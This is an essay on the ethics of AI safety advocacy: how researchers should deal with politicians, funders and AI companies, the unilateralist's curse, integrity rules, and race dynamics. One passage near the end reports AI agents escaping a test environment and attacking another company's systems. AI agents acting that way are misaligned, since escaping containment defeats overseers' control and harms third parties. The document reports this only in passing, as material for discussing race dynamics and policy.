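# The ethics of AI safety advocacy: dealing with politicians, funders and companies

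## Who has to cooperate, and why it raises ethical questions

AI safety advocacy means persuading lawmakers, donors and technology companies to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, which includes the risk of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. The researchers and campaigners who do this work form a loose network called the AI safety movement. It has no leader or membership list, and its members disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should be building advanced AI at all. The ethics of their advocacy concerns what they should tell the people whose help they need, what they should accept from them, and when they should refuse to work with them.

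Suppose a researcher who thinks AI might cause human extinction has ten minutes with a senator, enough time for one message. She could say "this could kill everyone", "China will get there first" or "your voters are worried".

The first is what she believes, but the senator may find it absurd and refuse to meet the next researcher who asks. The second could hold a politician's attention better. But if she privately thinks that racing is the main danger, she would be giving a reason that does not move her, and the senator could sensibly conclude that the United States should build faster. Polling supports the third. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article, cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It also cites a 2025 poll by the group Seismic in which extinction ranked last among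 the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A senator who hears that voters are worried may therefore write a bill about data centres.

She could say any of the three sentences without lying, but the choice still raises questions about whether she is being honest about her real reason, whether she should appeal to fear, national rivalry or the wish for re-election, and what the senator will do next.

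### Four parties and their interests

Besides researchers and advocates, the parties that matter most are politicians, funders, and the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

| Party | What it can give | What it wants | What it can corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and advocates | Technical knowledge, early warnings, draft policies | Lower catastrophic risk; also jobs, standing and a hearing | Public debate, by overstating a case; a company's image, by vouching for it too easily |
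| Politicians | Binding law, public money, treaties | Votes, campaign funds, national advantage | The message, which drifts towards what voters or a party already believe |
| Funders | Salaries, new organisations, time to work without a product | Signs that the money did good; a say in strategy | Research agendas, and grantees' willingness to criticise |
| Frontier AI companies | Access to the best models, well-paid safety posts, restraint | Revenue, talent, a lead over rivals, tolerable rules | Employees' judgement, and the meaning of "safety research" |

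Funders have unusual power over grantees in AI safety because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental giving, where a donor can measure carbon emissions or water quality. A donor to AI safety has to rely on indirect signs of success, and which signs count depends on the donor's own theory of how AI will develop. A grantee who rejects that theory can therefore appear to be failing, even if nobody means to punish dissent.

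The companies are the hardest case, since they employ many of the people who worry about them. In 2022, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten to picture oil firms and environmental activists as one friendly "fossil fuel community" that goes to the same parties. He still thought the case for breaking off the friendship was weak, because the companies funded real safety teams, gave them the latest models and listened to proposals for common safety policies. A campaign to shame the companies would also most affect those most responsive to criticism, and help rivals who cared less get ahead.

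Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, came to a much darker view. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) argues that safety researchers at the three leading companies did a great deal to make AI more powerful while describing the work as alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He says their colleagues mostly kept quiet because they were afraid to criticise powerful people. His claims about other people's motives are inferences, and some of those people would reject them. But he has direct knowledge of his own motives, and he writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

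That admission is a reason to include researchers and advocates in the table. They too have careers, friends and reputations to protect, and an advocate who sees only the other three parties as self-interested will misjudge her own side.

### From mailing lists to legislatures

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any mental task. Campos and Schiff write that by 2005 its staff had realised that AGI might wipe out humanity, and the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same decade. Members of the two groups argued for years on mailing lists, and a wider circle formed around the blog LessWrong. In the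 2010s this circle increasingly overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The circle was small but very well connected. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first backer, and people with ties to the circle later helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk around 2016 and had given $330 million to the field by 2023.

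OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI risk to much wider public attention. In 2023 the heads of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the AI safety movement shifted much of its effort from technical research to policy. Lawmakers began to listen. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. Few people in the circle of 2005 would have expected this support, though it is still far from a law. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Opponents had organised too. According to Transformer, Leading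 the Future, a pro-AI network of super PACs (US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had reported funds of more than $75 million before the 2026 elections.

### Three kinds of ethics, and a dispute about rules

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results, so a consequentialist in the senator's office would ask which sentence would lower catastrophic risk the most. Under rule-based ethics, or deontology, some acts, such as deceiving people, are wrong even when they would lead to a better result, so the researcher should first ask whether she would be misleading the senator. A virtue ethicist starts from character, and would ask what an honest and courageous person would do in her place and what sort of person each choice would make her if it became a habit.

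Many people close to the movement lean towards the first view. When Rethink Charity (2019) surveyed effective altruists and collected 2,513 valid responses, 80.7% identified with consequentialism. The figure is old, the sample was not random, and effective altruists are not the same group as AI safety advocates. Still, the survey helps explain why the status of rules keeps coming up. Someone who judges acts by their results can follow a rule against deception for years, but when deception seems likely to prevent a catastrophe, she needs a further reason to keep following it.

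One such reason is based on consequences. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue that honesty and reliability have small direct benefits but large indirect ones, because they build the reputation and trust that later work depends on. They conclude that effective altruists should be much more intellectually honest than ordinary morality requires, even volunteering important arguments against their own views. They call their analysis cursory and their conclusions tentative, and they measure none of these effects. Their argument also allows exceptions, because lying can have better consequences overall if the stakes of one conversation are high enough.

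Another reason for fixed rules is that people judge consequences badly when they have something to gain from the answer. Ngo points out that the future could unfold in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find a scenario in which taking the job she wants, or staying silent when she prefers to, would help. A fixed rule is supposed to keep her from relying on that judgment.

Commenters on an earlier post by Ngo, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), disagreed about whether following rules protects people from rationalisation. One objected that people can rationalise their choice of rules just as easily as their judgments about consequences. A group may agree that integrity matters but disagree about whether honesty means never stating a falsehood or leaving people with an accurate picture of all the important facts. Another replied that once a community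 has settled on a rule, changing it is harder and other people notice. Evidence about consequences, by contrast, shifts all the time, so a self-serving change of mind can pass for an honest update.

The reply seems right about rules that people adopt in public and in advance. But it doesn't settle which rule to adopt, and that choice matters a good deal in the senator's office. "Your voters are worried" passes the test of never stating a falsehood, but it may fail the stricter test because the senator could come away believing that the voters and the researcher have the same worry.

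### Ethics at the level of a movement

The researcher is part of a movement, although the points so far would also apply if she were acting alone. Her being part of a movement has two consequences that make the ethics of a movement different from the ethics of one conscientious person.

The first is that outsiders judge the group by its members. If the senator catches her exaggerating, he will discount the next safety researcher too, even a scrupulous one. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt add that the public already half expects consequentialists to be callous and to break rules, so a scandal among effective altruists could discredit the idea of choosing good works by their results.

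Suppose fifty advocates each brief one politician, and each can exaggerate a little. Exaggerating adds 5 points of persuasion to the advocate's own meeting, but because politicians compare notes, it also takes 0.2 points from each of the fifty advocates. An advocate who considers only his own meeting will exaggerate, because he gains 4.8 points. If all fifty do the same, each gains 5 points and loses 50 × 0.2 = 10, which leaves each of them 5 points worse off than if everyone had told the truth.

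Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. An advocate who cared about the common goal, and not just about his own meeting, would only need to compare the full 10-point loss from his exaggeration with the 5-point gain to decide to stick to the truth.

Judging each act by its own effects is not enough when an effect appears only if many people act the same way. One researcher telling one senator that China will build advanced AI first changes almost nothing. If two hundred researchers say it over two years, Congress may come to think of AI as a race and have made up its mind before an advocate proposes a treaty with China. Each researcher could still truthfully say that her conversation made no difference. *Doing good together*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the underlying habit "single-player" thinking, which means choosing the best act as if everyone else's behaviour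 were fixed. That assumption is often fair for a donor among strangers, but it gives wrong answers in a community whose members watch and respond to each other.

As a remedy, Ngo proposes assuming that you are choosing on behalf of many more people than yourself. He gives six reasons. Your conduct sets norms for the field. Other people copy it. Underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it. People who are right about one neglected problem tend to be right about others, so your work may count for more than most. People who reason as you do will probably reach the same decision. The last reason is the Kantian intuition that you should act only on principles you could want everybody to follow. The reasons about norms and copying apply only to conduct that others can see. The ones about similar reasoners and Kant also cover private choices, though a reader has to accept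 some contested philosophy to find them persuasive.

Someone who followed the principle would be much less likely to join a company she thought unethical in order to limit the damage from inside. This effect is intended, but it depends on how she describes her choice. She could ask whether every safety researcher should join, or whether a few people with rare security skills should. The answers can differ, and she is free to pick the question that suits her. Ngo admits that the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions, and recommends erring towards applying it too much.

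Funders may also have to cooperate. In the discussion below the post, a reader from a research group called ACS recalled that in early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable and chose not to write them up. The reader said that nobody gives credit for this kind of restraint and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A later comment in the thread suggested that a movement would probably do better to change what gets rewarded than to rely on self-sacrifice. One group's experience proves little, but if it is typical, funders who want restraint will have to pay for it.

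### Two recurring questions

AI safety advocates have to decide which human motives to appeal to. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and their children. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on those grievances would drop extinction risk and squander its experts' credibility. They disagree partly about a factual question, which is whether people who join because of one worry can come to share another. Advocates also have to decide whether to appeal to an executive's ambition, a donor's wish to be important or a senator's patriotism.

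The other question is how to avoid creating institutions whose incentives raise catastrophic risk. A company founded by idealists to build AI safely still has to raise money and keep up with competitors. Whatever its founders intended, it will face pressure to cut safety work to avoid falling behind, which is known as race dynamics. Governments can make the same mistake. If the senator is persuaded by the line about China, he may vote for a national programme to build advanced AI first. That programme would have a budget, and its director and several thousand employees would need the race to continue.

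## Early rules for people acting on behalf of everyone, 2012 to 2019

A well-meaning scientist has already set off a national weapons programme by confiding in colleagues. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He first vowed to tell nobody, because he thought the discovery threatened mankind, and other physicists may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, and Britain's atomic bomb project followed. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

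Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, tell this story without calling Rotblat's decision a mistake, because they think it may be too soon to judge. They emphasize that several physicists could have spoken and only one needed to. They call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them decides for the rest, so harmful steps are taken too often. Stuart Armstrong had used the name in the title of a 2012 paper, and the three researchers had made the argument in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*.

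### How the curse works

Suppose that N people can each take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Nobody knows its true value to the world. Each person forms an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. Each person goes ahead if her own estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, she will wrongly approve of it with some probability p, and the chance that at least one of the N people goes ahead is

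P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an action has a true value of −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a person will wrongly take the action only if she overestimates its value by more than 1. This happens 15.9% of the time, so she holds back the other 84.1%. If five people can each act and their errors are independent, all five hold back only 0.841^5 = 42% of the time, so at least one person takes the harmful action in 58% of cases. With ten people, the figure is 82%. The risk rises with the number of people even though none of them is more reckless, selfish or biased than the single person.

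As a group grows, the average of its estimates becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate drifts further above the truth, and the highest estimate decides whether anyone acts. Economists call the same problem at auctions the winner's curse, because the winner is usually the bidder who most overrated the prize. The reverse problem arises when any one person can block something good. If five people each hold a veto over a treaty with a true value of +1, at least one of them will wrongly use it 58% of the time.

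The assumption of independent errors is weak for AI safety advocates, who read the same essays and talk to each other constantly. If five people always made the same errors, they would do the harmful thing 16% of the time, just like one person. Shared errors therefore make the curse milder, but they also make the usual cure less effective, because people who make the same error will vote the same wrong way.

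### Pooling, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. The obvious first step is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But this may be slow, or impossible if nobody knows who else could act, and sometimes whether to share the information is itself in dispute. People may also still disagree afterwards.

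Someone who can't consult the others can correct her own estimate instead. She assumes that hers is the highest, and asks what the action would be worth if everybody else had considered it and declined. Sensible bidders lower their bids for the same reason. If the true values of possible actions are spread around zero as widely as the errors are, then by the paper's calculation each of four people should act only when her estimate is above 1. In the example, this rule cuts the chance of the harmful action from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still happens 94% of the time.

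She can also keep her opinion but let the group decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". She might follow existing laws and customs, call a vote, or guess how a vote would go and act on that. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because only one person, rather than five, could then make the mistake. American microbiologists took a similar group approach in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. Scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year.

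The model's assumptions give these results for a group of five:

| How the five decide | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One member decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

A vote does nearly as well as full pooling and takes much less discussion, but it is hard to decide who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot take an action only because they judged it unwise long ago and never acquired the means. For example, a poll of advocates who know senators would leave out people who never met one because they thought lobbying was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, but they leave the question open.

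### When the dissenter is right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. If Ellsberg had followed the principle of conformity, the public might not have learned what they contained.

Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, builds on that concession to defend people who act alone. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, criticizes people for invoking the curse against anyone who acts alone, including those who have already allowed for their own fallibility.

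"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives several answers. People may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. Ellsberg might also have won a vote that included the public. That would make his leak consistent with the principle, but it also makes the principle easy to evade, because a would-be leaker can nearly always think of an electorate that would agree with her. The best answer is that other pressures, such as deference to authority, have often held people back too much, so the curse brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. On this view, the case for conforming is strong only where the pull towards acting alone is greater than the pressure against it.

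An advocate can check whether her situation pushes her toward silence or toward speaking. An engineer at an AI company who has doubts about a product stands to lose her salary, her shares and many of her friends if she speaks, so a norm of deferring to colleagues would add to an already strong pressure to stay silent. A researcher with a startling result and a journalist's phone number is under pressure to speak, and has more reason to consult others first.

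An advocate meeting a senator falls somewhere between these cases. An ordinary briefing that goes badly does little lasting damage, although it may make the next one harder to get. Before approaching congressional staffers in 2023, an advocate writing under the name Orpheus consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that most found the question important but confusing, several were in favour, and one prominent person was firmly against. Orpheus went ahead, and was right not to treat one objection as decisive. Under the model, if ten advisers each had a veto over a worthwhile briefing, at least one would wrongly use it 82% of the time.

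An advocate who tells a senator that China will get to advanced AI first can't take the idea back. If fifty advocates have access to politicians, only one of them has to think the argument is clever for a politician to hear it. She should therefore find out what the others think before using it. If there is no time, she should have a much better reason than a mild feeling that it would help.

### Choosing as if everyone knew

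Consulting colleagues helps an advocate who doesn't know whether her plan is good, but it helps less when she knows exactly what she would gain by misleading someone and expects never to be caught. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, offered a rule for the second case in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He compares the consequences of his options as any consequentialist would, except that he pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

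Suppose a staffer tells an advocate in confidence that her boss is about to drop an AI bill. Knowing this is worth 10 to the advocate, and leaking it to the press would be worth another 3. If the advocate considers only what happens after she hears the secret, she compares 13 with 10 and leaks. Under Christiano's rule, leaking is worth 0, because a staffer who knew she would leak would never have told her. Keeping the secret is still worth 10, so she keeps it.

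Christiano justifies counting an effect on a conversation that has already happened by pointing to how people form expectations of him. They draw on their past dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he will do, and their reading of his face. Each source gives him some reason to be what he would like them to expect, and he thinks these reasons together come close to matching the imaginary effect. Part of the argument depends on updateless decision theory, roughly the view that you should follow the policy you would have chosen before learning your situation. Readers who reject that theory will find the argument weaker, but can still accept the points about reputation.

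He also argues that secrecy offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of noticing that Bob has cheated her, and a penalty of 10 would deter him. If her chance of noticing were only 5%, the penalty would have to be 100. People tend to treat cheating that was unlikely to be discovered as strong evidence of bad character, so the penalty may rise enough to keep Bob's expected loss about the same.

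Christiano's rule is stricter in some ways than a ban on false statements. Suppose a researcher truthfully tells a senator, "Your voters are worried." If he would feel tricked on learning why she picked that sentence, she should count his annoyance as a reason not to say it, even though he will probably never find out. He may not mind, since senators meet lobbyists every day and expect them to choose their arguments.

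In other ways the rule is looser. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano says he would probably lie if declining to answer a question would give away a secret, and he treats a promise as a strong reason to do what he said, but one that other reasons can outweigh. He saw little use in firmer rules, because the people he knew who took promises most seriously hardly ever made any. Someone bound only by the literal wording of a promise also seemed to him barely more useful as an ally than someone without scruples. Six years later he still broadly endorsed the rule, but he had come to think that his attempts to justify all such norms by their consequences involved "some motivated cognition".

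*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) raises a related doubt. People find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids lies to protect a reputation, so they may trust a person less if they can tell she values integrity for the trust it brings. This is surely true of friends, but it matters less to a senator, who mainly needs to know whether the next briefing will be accurate.

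In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo raises a deeper objection, that Christiano's rule assumes everyone is fully informed. He considers a safety researcher deciding whether to criticise her employer. Under the rule, she compares being known as someone who criticises her employer with being known as someone who doesn't. The second may look acceptable, because outsiders who know that she never criticises the company will read nothing into her silence. But real outsiders don't know this, so when they see that a thoughtful person works there and has not complained, they trust the company more. The worst harm comes from this mistake, which the rule leaves out of the comparison.

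Ngo was writing about Christiano's time at OpenAI. He could find no public criticism of the company by Christiano from that period, though he adds that he and most of his colleagues there did no better. A defender of the rule could reply that a person who acts as if everyone knew should then tell them, for example by announcing that she never comments on her employer and that nobody should take her silence for approval. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. The gap can therefore be closed, but only with a further rule about disclosure.

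An employer may also forbid the disclosure. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed agreements not to disparage the company, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. Its list included Christiano, by then head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano said that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement and had not spoken about it publicly before. He disputed a critic's account of its legal and practical effect, and said he held no OpenAI shares when he entered government. Still, people who relied on his judgment of AI companies would have wanted to know about the agreement, and for years they did not.

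According to a commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Christiano proposed an institutional answer to this kind of problem in 2018. Companies would mark certain public statements, and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions to them for everyone to see. No single employee would have to be brave, and outsiders would learn very little from an unmarked statement.

### The case for being unusually considerate

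The norms of 2016 and 2017 were mostly about trust between people who expected to keep working together. *Considering Considerateness*, by Stefan Schubert and Owen Cotton-Barratt with Ben Garfinkel, defines a considerate person as someone who treats others in a way notably guided by how those others would like to be treated. This definition covers honesty, friendliness, reliability and modesty.

The three authors say such conduct indirectly affects four things: a person's standing in her community, trust within that community, the community's reputation outside, and trust in society at large. Her standing matters more in a small field than in a big city, because she can't easily move somewhere nobody remembers her. Early habits also matter more in a movement that is about to grow, because newcomers learn from the people already there.

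Being considerate also has drawbacks. People who answer every frivolous question get more of them. An advocate who sends a busy staffer three emails imposes on him, but the third may be the one that alerts him to a neglected danger, and Schubert and Cotton-Barratt accept that good manners can't remove this conflict. They also compare considerateness to an investment, which is worth less to somebody who thinks the next few years will be decisive, as many AI safety advocates do. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Someone with that outlook has less reason to build public trust slowly, although a good reputation with a senator can help within months.

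A bigger problem is that powerful people want to be treated gently. Ngo blames the movement's charitable norms, as well as fear, for its silence about self-serving reasoning and lies at AI companies. When he reread an old post about the lack of criticism of these companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, apparently because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. Being considerate to OpenAI in this way was unhelpful to everyone who needed to know about the company. *Considering Considerateness* recommends unusual honesty as well as friendliness, so following it need not lead to this kind of silence. But it puts both under one heading, and people dealing with an executive who dislikes criticism will have to choose between them.

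### To whom should an advocate answer?

By 2019 Oliver Habryka had spent four years working at LessWrong, at the Centre for Effective Altruism and on a fund that makes grants for the long-term future. He first thought that communities should find people with good judgment and give them power. He came to believe from experience that even those people need to be accountable to someone, and that they should choose carefully who that is.

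Habryka defines integrity as acting in accordance with your stated beliefs. Accountability means having other people check whether you do. He sees a trade-off in the size of the audience. A very large audience can judge you only by principles that nearly everyone shares and understands, so an organisation that tries to answer to "the public" tends to become vague. When people misread a statement, the organisation says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until it speaks only through a press office. If the audience is tiny, or thinks just as you do, nobody will notice when your conduct stops matching your words.

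He recommends having a small group of trusted people look closely at what you do, with enough openness that the wider public can see how they judge you. Auditors and charity boards are familiar examples. An advocate in Washington could send notes of every meeting to a former staffer, a researcher who doubts her policy ideas and someone from another organisation, and publish the names of all three. The arrangement would do little good if all three depended on the same AI company for their jobs.

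Habryka also warns that integrity can make people stubborn. If critics attack someone whenever she departs from an earlier statement, she will keep defending it even after the evidence contradicts it. If she explains her reasons to a close group, they can tell an honest change of mind from a convenient one better than a crowd can.

### When the other side does not cooperate

Rules that rely on trust are easiest to follow when the trust is mutual. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet on their own. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth also wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the four should let it take part, because it would influence their decision without giving up any of its own freedom.

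A fifth nation left out of the agreement can still act, but restraint by the other four greatly reduces the risk. If the action's true value is −1, the chance that someone takes it falls from 58% to about 17% when the four act only if at least three of them agree. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the fifth nation. These figures assume that it judges the action as impartially as the others do. An AI company that will make money by going ahead probably does not, so the real figure would be higher.

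In 2016 Christiano was willing to harm someone who had wronged him believing they would face no consequences, even if the harm did no direct good. By 2022 he was mostly unwilling to do so unless the person had accepted the penalty in advance, for instance by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. Similarly, if a developer promises outside testing before each release, advocates can ask it to agree at the same time that the testers will announce any release that skipped the tests.

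Schubert and Cotton-Barratt think that someone's bad behaviour can be a good reason to be less friendly, respectful and cooperative towards them, preferably with an explanation. They don't think it justifies less honesty or integrity, because third parties take those as signs of how a person treats everyone. A campaigner who catches a company breaking its word could cancel a joint workshop and tell reporters why, but she should still describe the breach accurately.

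None of this is much help to an employee whose company controls both the information and the procedure for sharing it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged misconduct included giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond this and that nobody lost a job for raising concerns.

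Bostrom and colleagues would normally have an employee defer to existing rules, but they admit that this can mean deferring to a biased procedure, and here the company under scrutiny had written the rules. It would be better to take a concern to Habryka's small group of trusted judges, if the company had agreed beforehand that its staff could talk to them. Without that agreement, an employee who thinks outsiders need to know something must either obey the rules or act alone.

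Before he lost his job, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. While he could say so, outsiders had some reason to think that his quieter colleagues were content. Now they can't tell whether a silent researcher at OpenAI is satisfied or afraid, and that would be so even if the company's account were entirely true.

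## How competition rewards cutting safety, and how advocacy can make it worse, from 2013

An AI company that spends six months on extra safety tests gives its rivals six months to catch up. If its managers think those rivals are careless, or would misuse powerful AI, they may decide that the responsible course is to test less and stay in front. The rivals' managers can reason the same way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. The model includes how much competitors would mind seeing each other win, which advocates can change through what they say.

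### The price of hostility

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned capability, c, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

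A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the strongest leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). It will therefore stay behind as long as

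s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity is 0.5, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. In the middle case, the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. It could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. The teams' skills and the lead are the same in all three cases, and only their feelings about each other differ.

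### More teams and more information

The danger also depends on how much skill matters compared with boldness. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is close to 0, teams have almost nothing to compete with except risk, and they abandon all precautions. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

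| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each has a smaller chance of winning by being careful. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower it. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that wins safely. With µ at 10, the risk falls from 1.3% for two teams to 0.5% for five.

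More surprisingly, the race in this model is never more dangerous when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is behind, or to cut its tests if it is leading but can't see a rival close behind. When teams do have information, knowing every team's capabilities can be safer than knowing only their own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

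Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, for instance through joint projects or shared discoveries. Where skill or enmity is high, they suggest that teams keep their progress secret, but they admit that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants companies to slow down together, because a company can hardly check that a rival is keeping its promise without learning how much progress the rival has made.

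### What the model leaves out

Precautions bring a team no advantage in the model, but real companies can gain from them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on this in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that once a few have done so, other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has a company to promote and gives no figures. But if careful companies do attract better engineers, the benefit of some precautions offsets their competitive disadvantage, and the model overestimates the pressure to drop them.

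The model also has one race, one winner and no warnings along the way, so teams never get to learn from a smaller accident. OpenAI had such a chance in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents, nearly all of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment and hundreds attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

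The model may be too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are, but real teams have to guess. The team that most underestimates the danger will tend to cut safety the most and so get ahead, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. People outside the race also have no say in it, and there is no government to set a minimum level of safety.

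The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the actual risk from AI. The direction of the effects is easier to believe, because it depends only on precautions taking some time and competitors caring who wins.

### Race talk

Telling a senator that "China will get there first" implies that the American lead is small and that losing it would be terrible. In the model, a smaller lead and greater enmity both reduce the front-runner's safety. A senator who believes the warning and acts on it may therefore help make the race more dangerous, even if the warning was exaggerated.

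In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning that talk of an AI race was a hazard separate from an actual race. They worried that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict between states more likely. But they accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI. They asked AI researchers to consider their own part in spreading the story and looked at other ways to describe the development of AI.

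Competition can also change why a country keeps its safety rules. Chatham House (2023) warned that governments in a race might skip ethical requirements if they felt they needed an advantage urgently enough, or come to value ethics mainly as a way of getting ahead. An official who supports safety testing because it will help America win has a reason to drop it once it seems to hurt America's chances.

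Technology companies have promoted the race story in Washington for their own reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how they did this through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay opposing AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk" of AI. A safety advocate who borrows the argument for one meeting is therefore repeating what her opponents say against the rules she wants. She can add that America should win safely, but the senator has probably heard many times that America should win, and may remember only that part.

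### The case for talking about China

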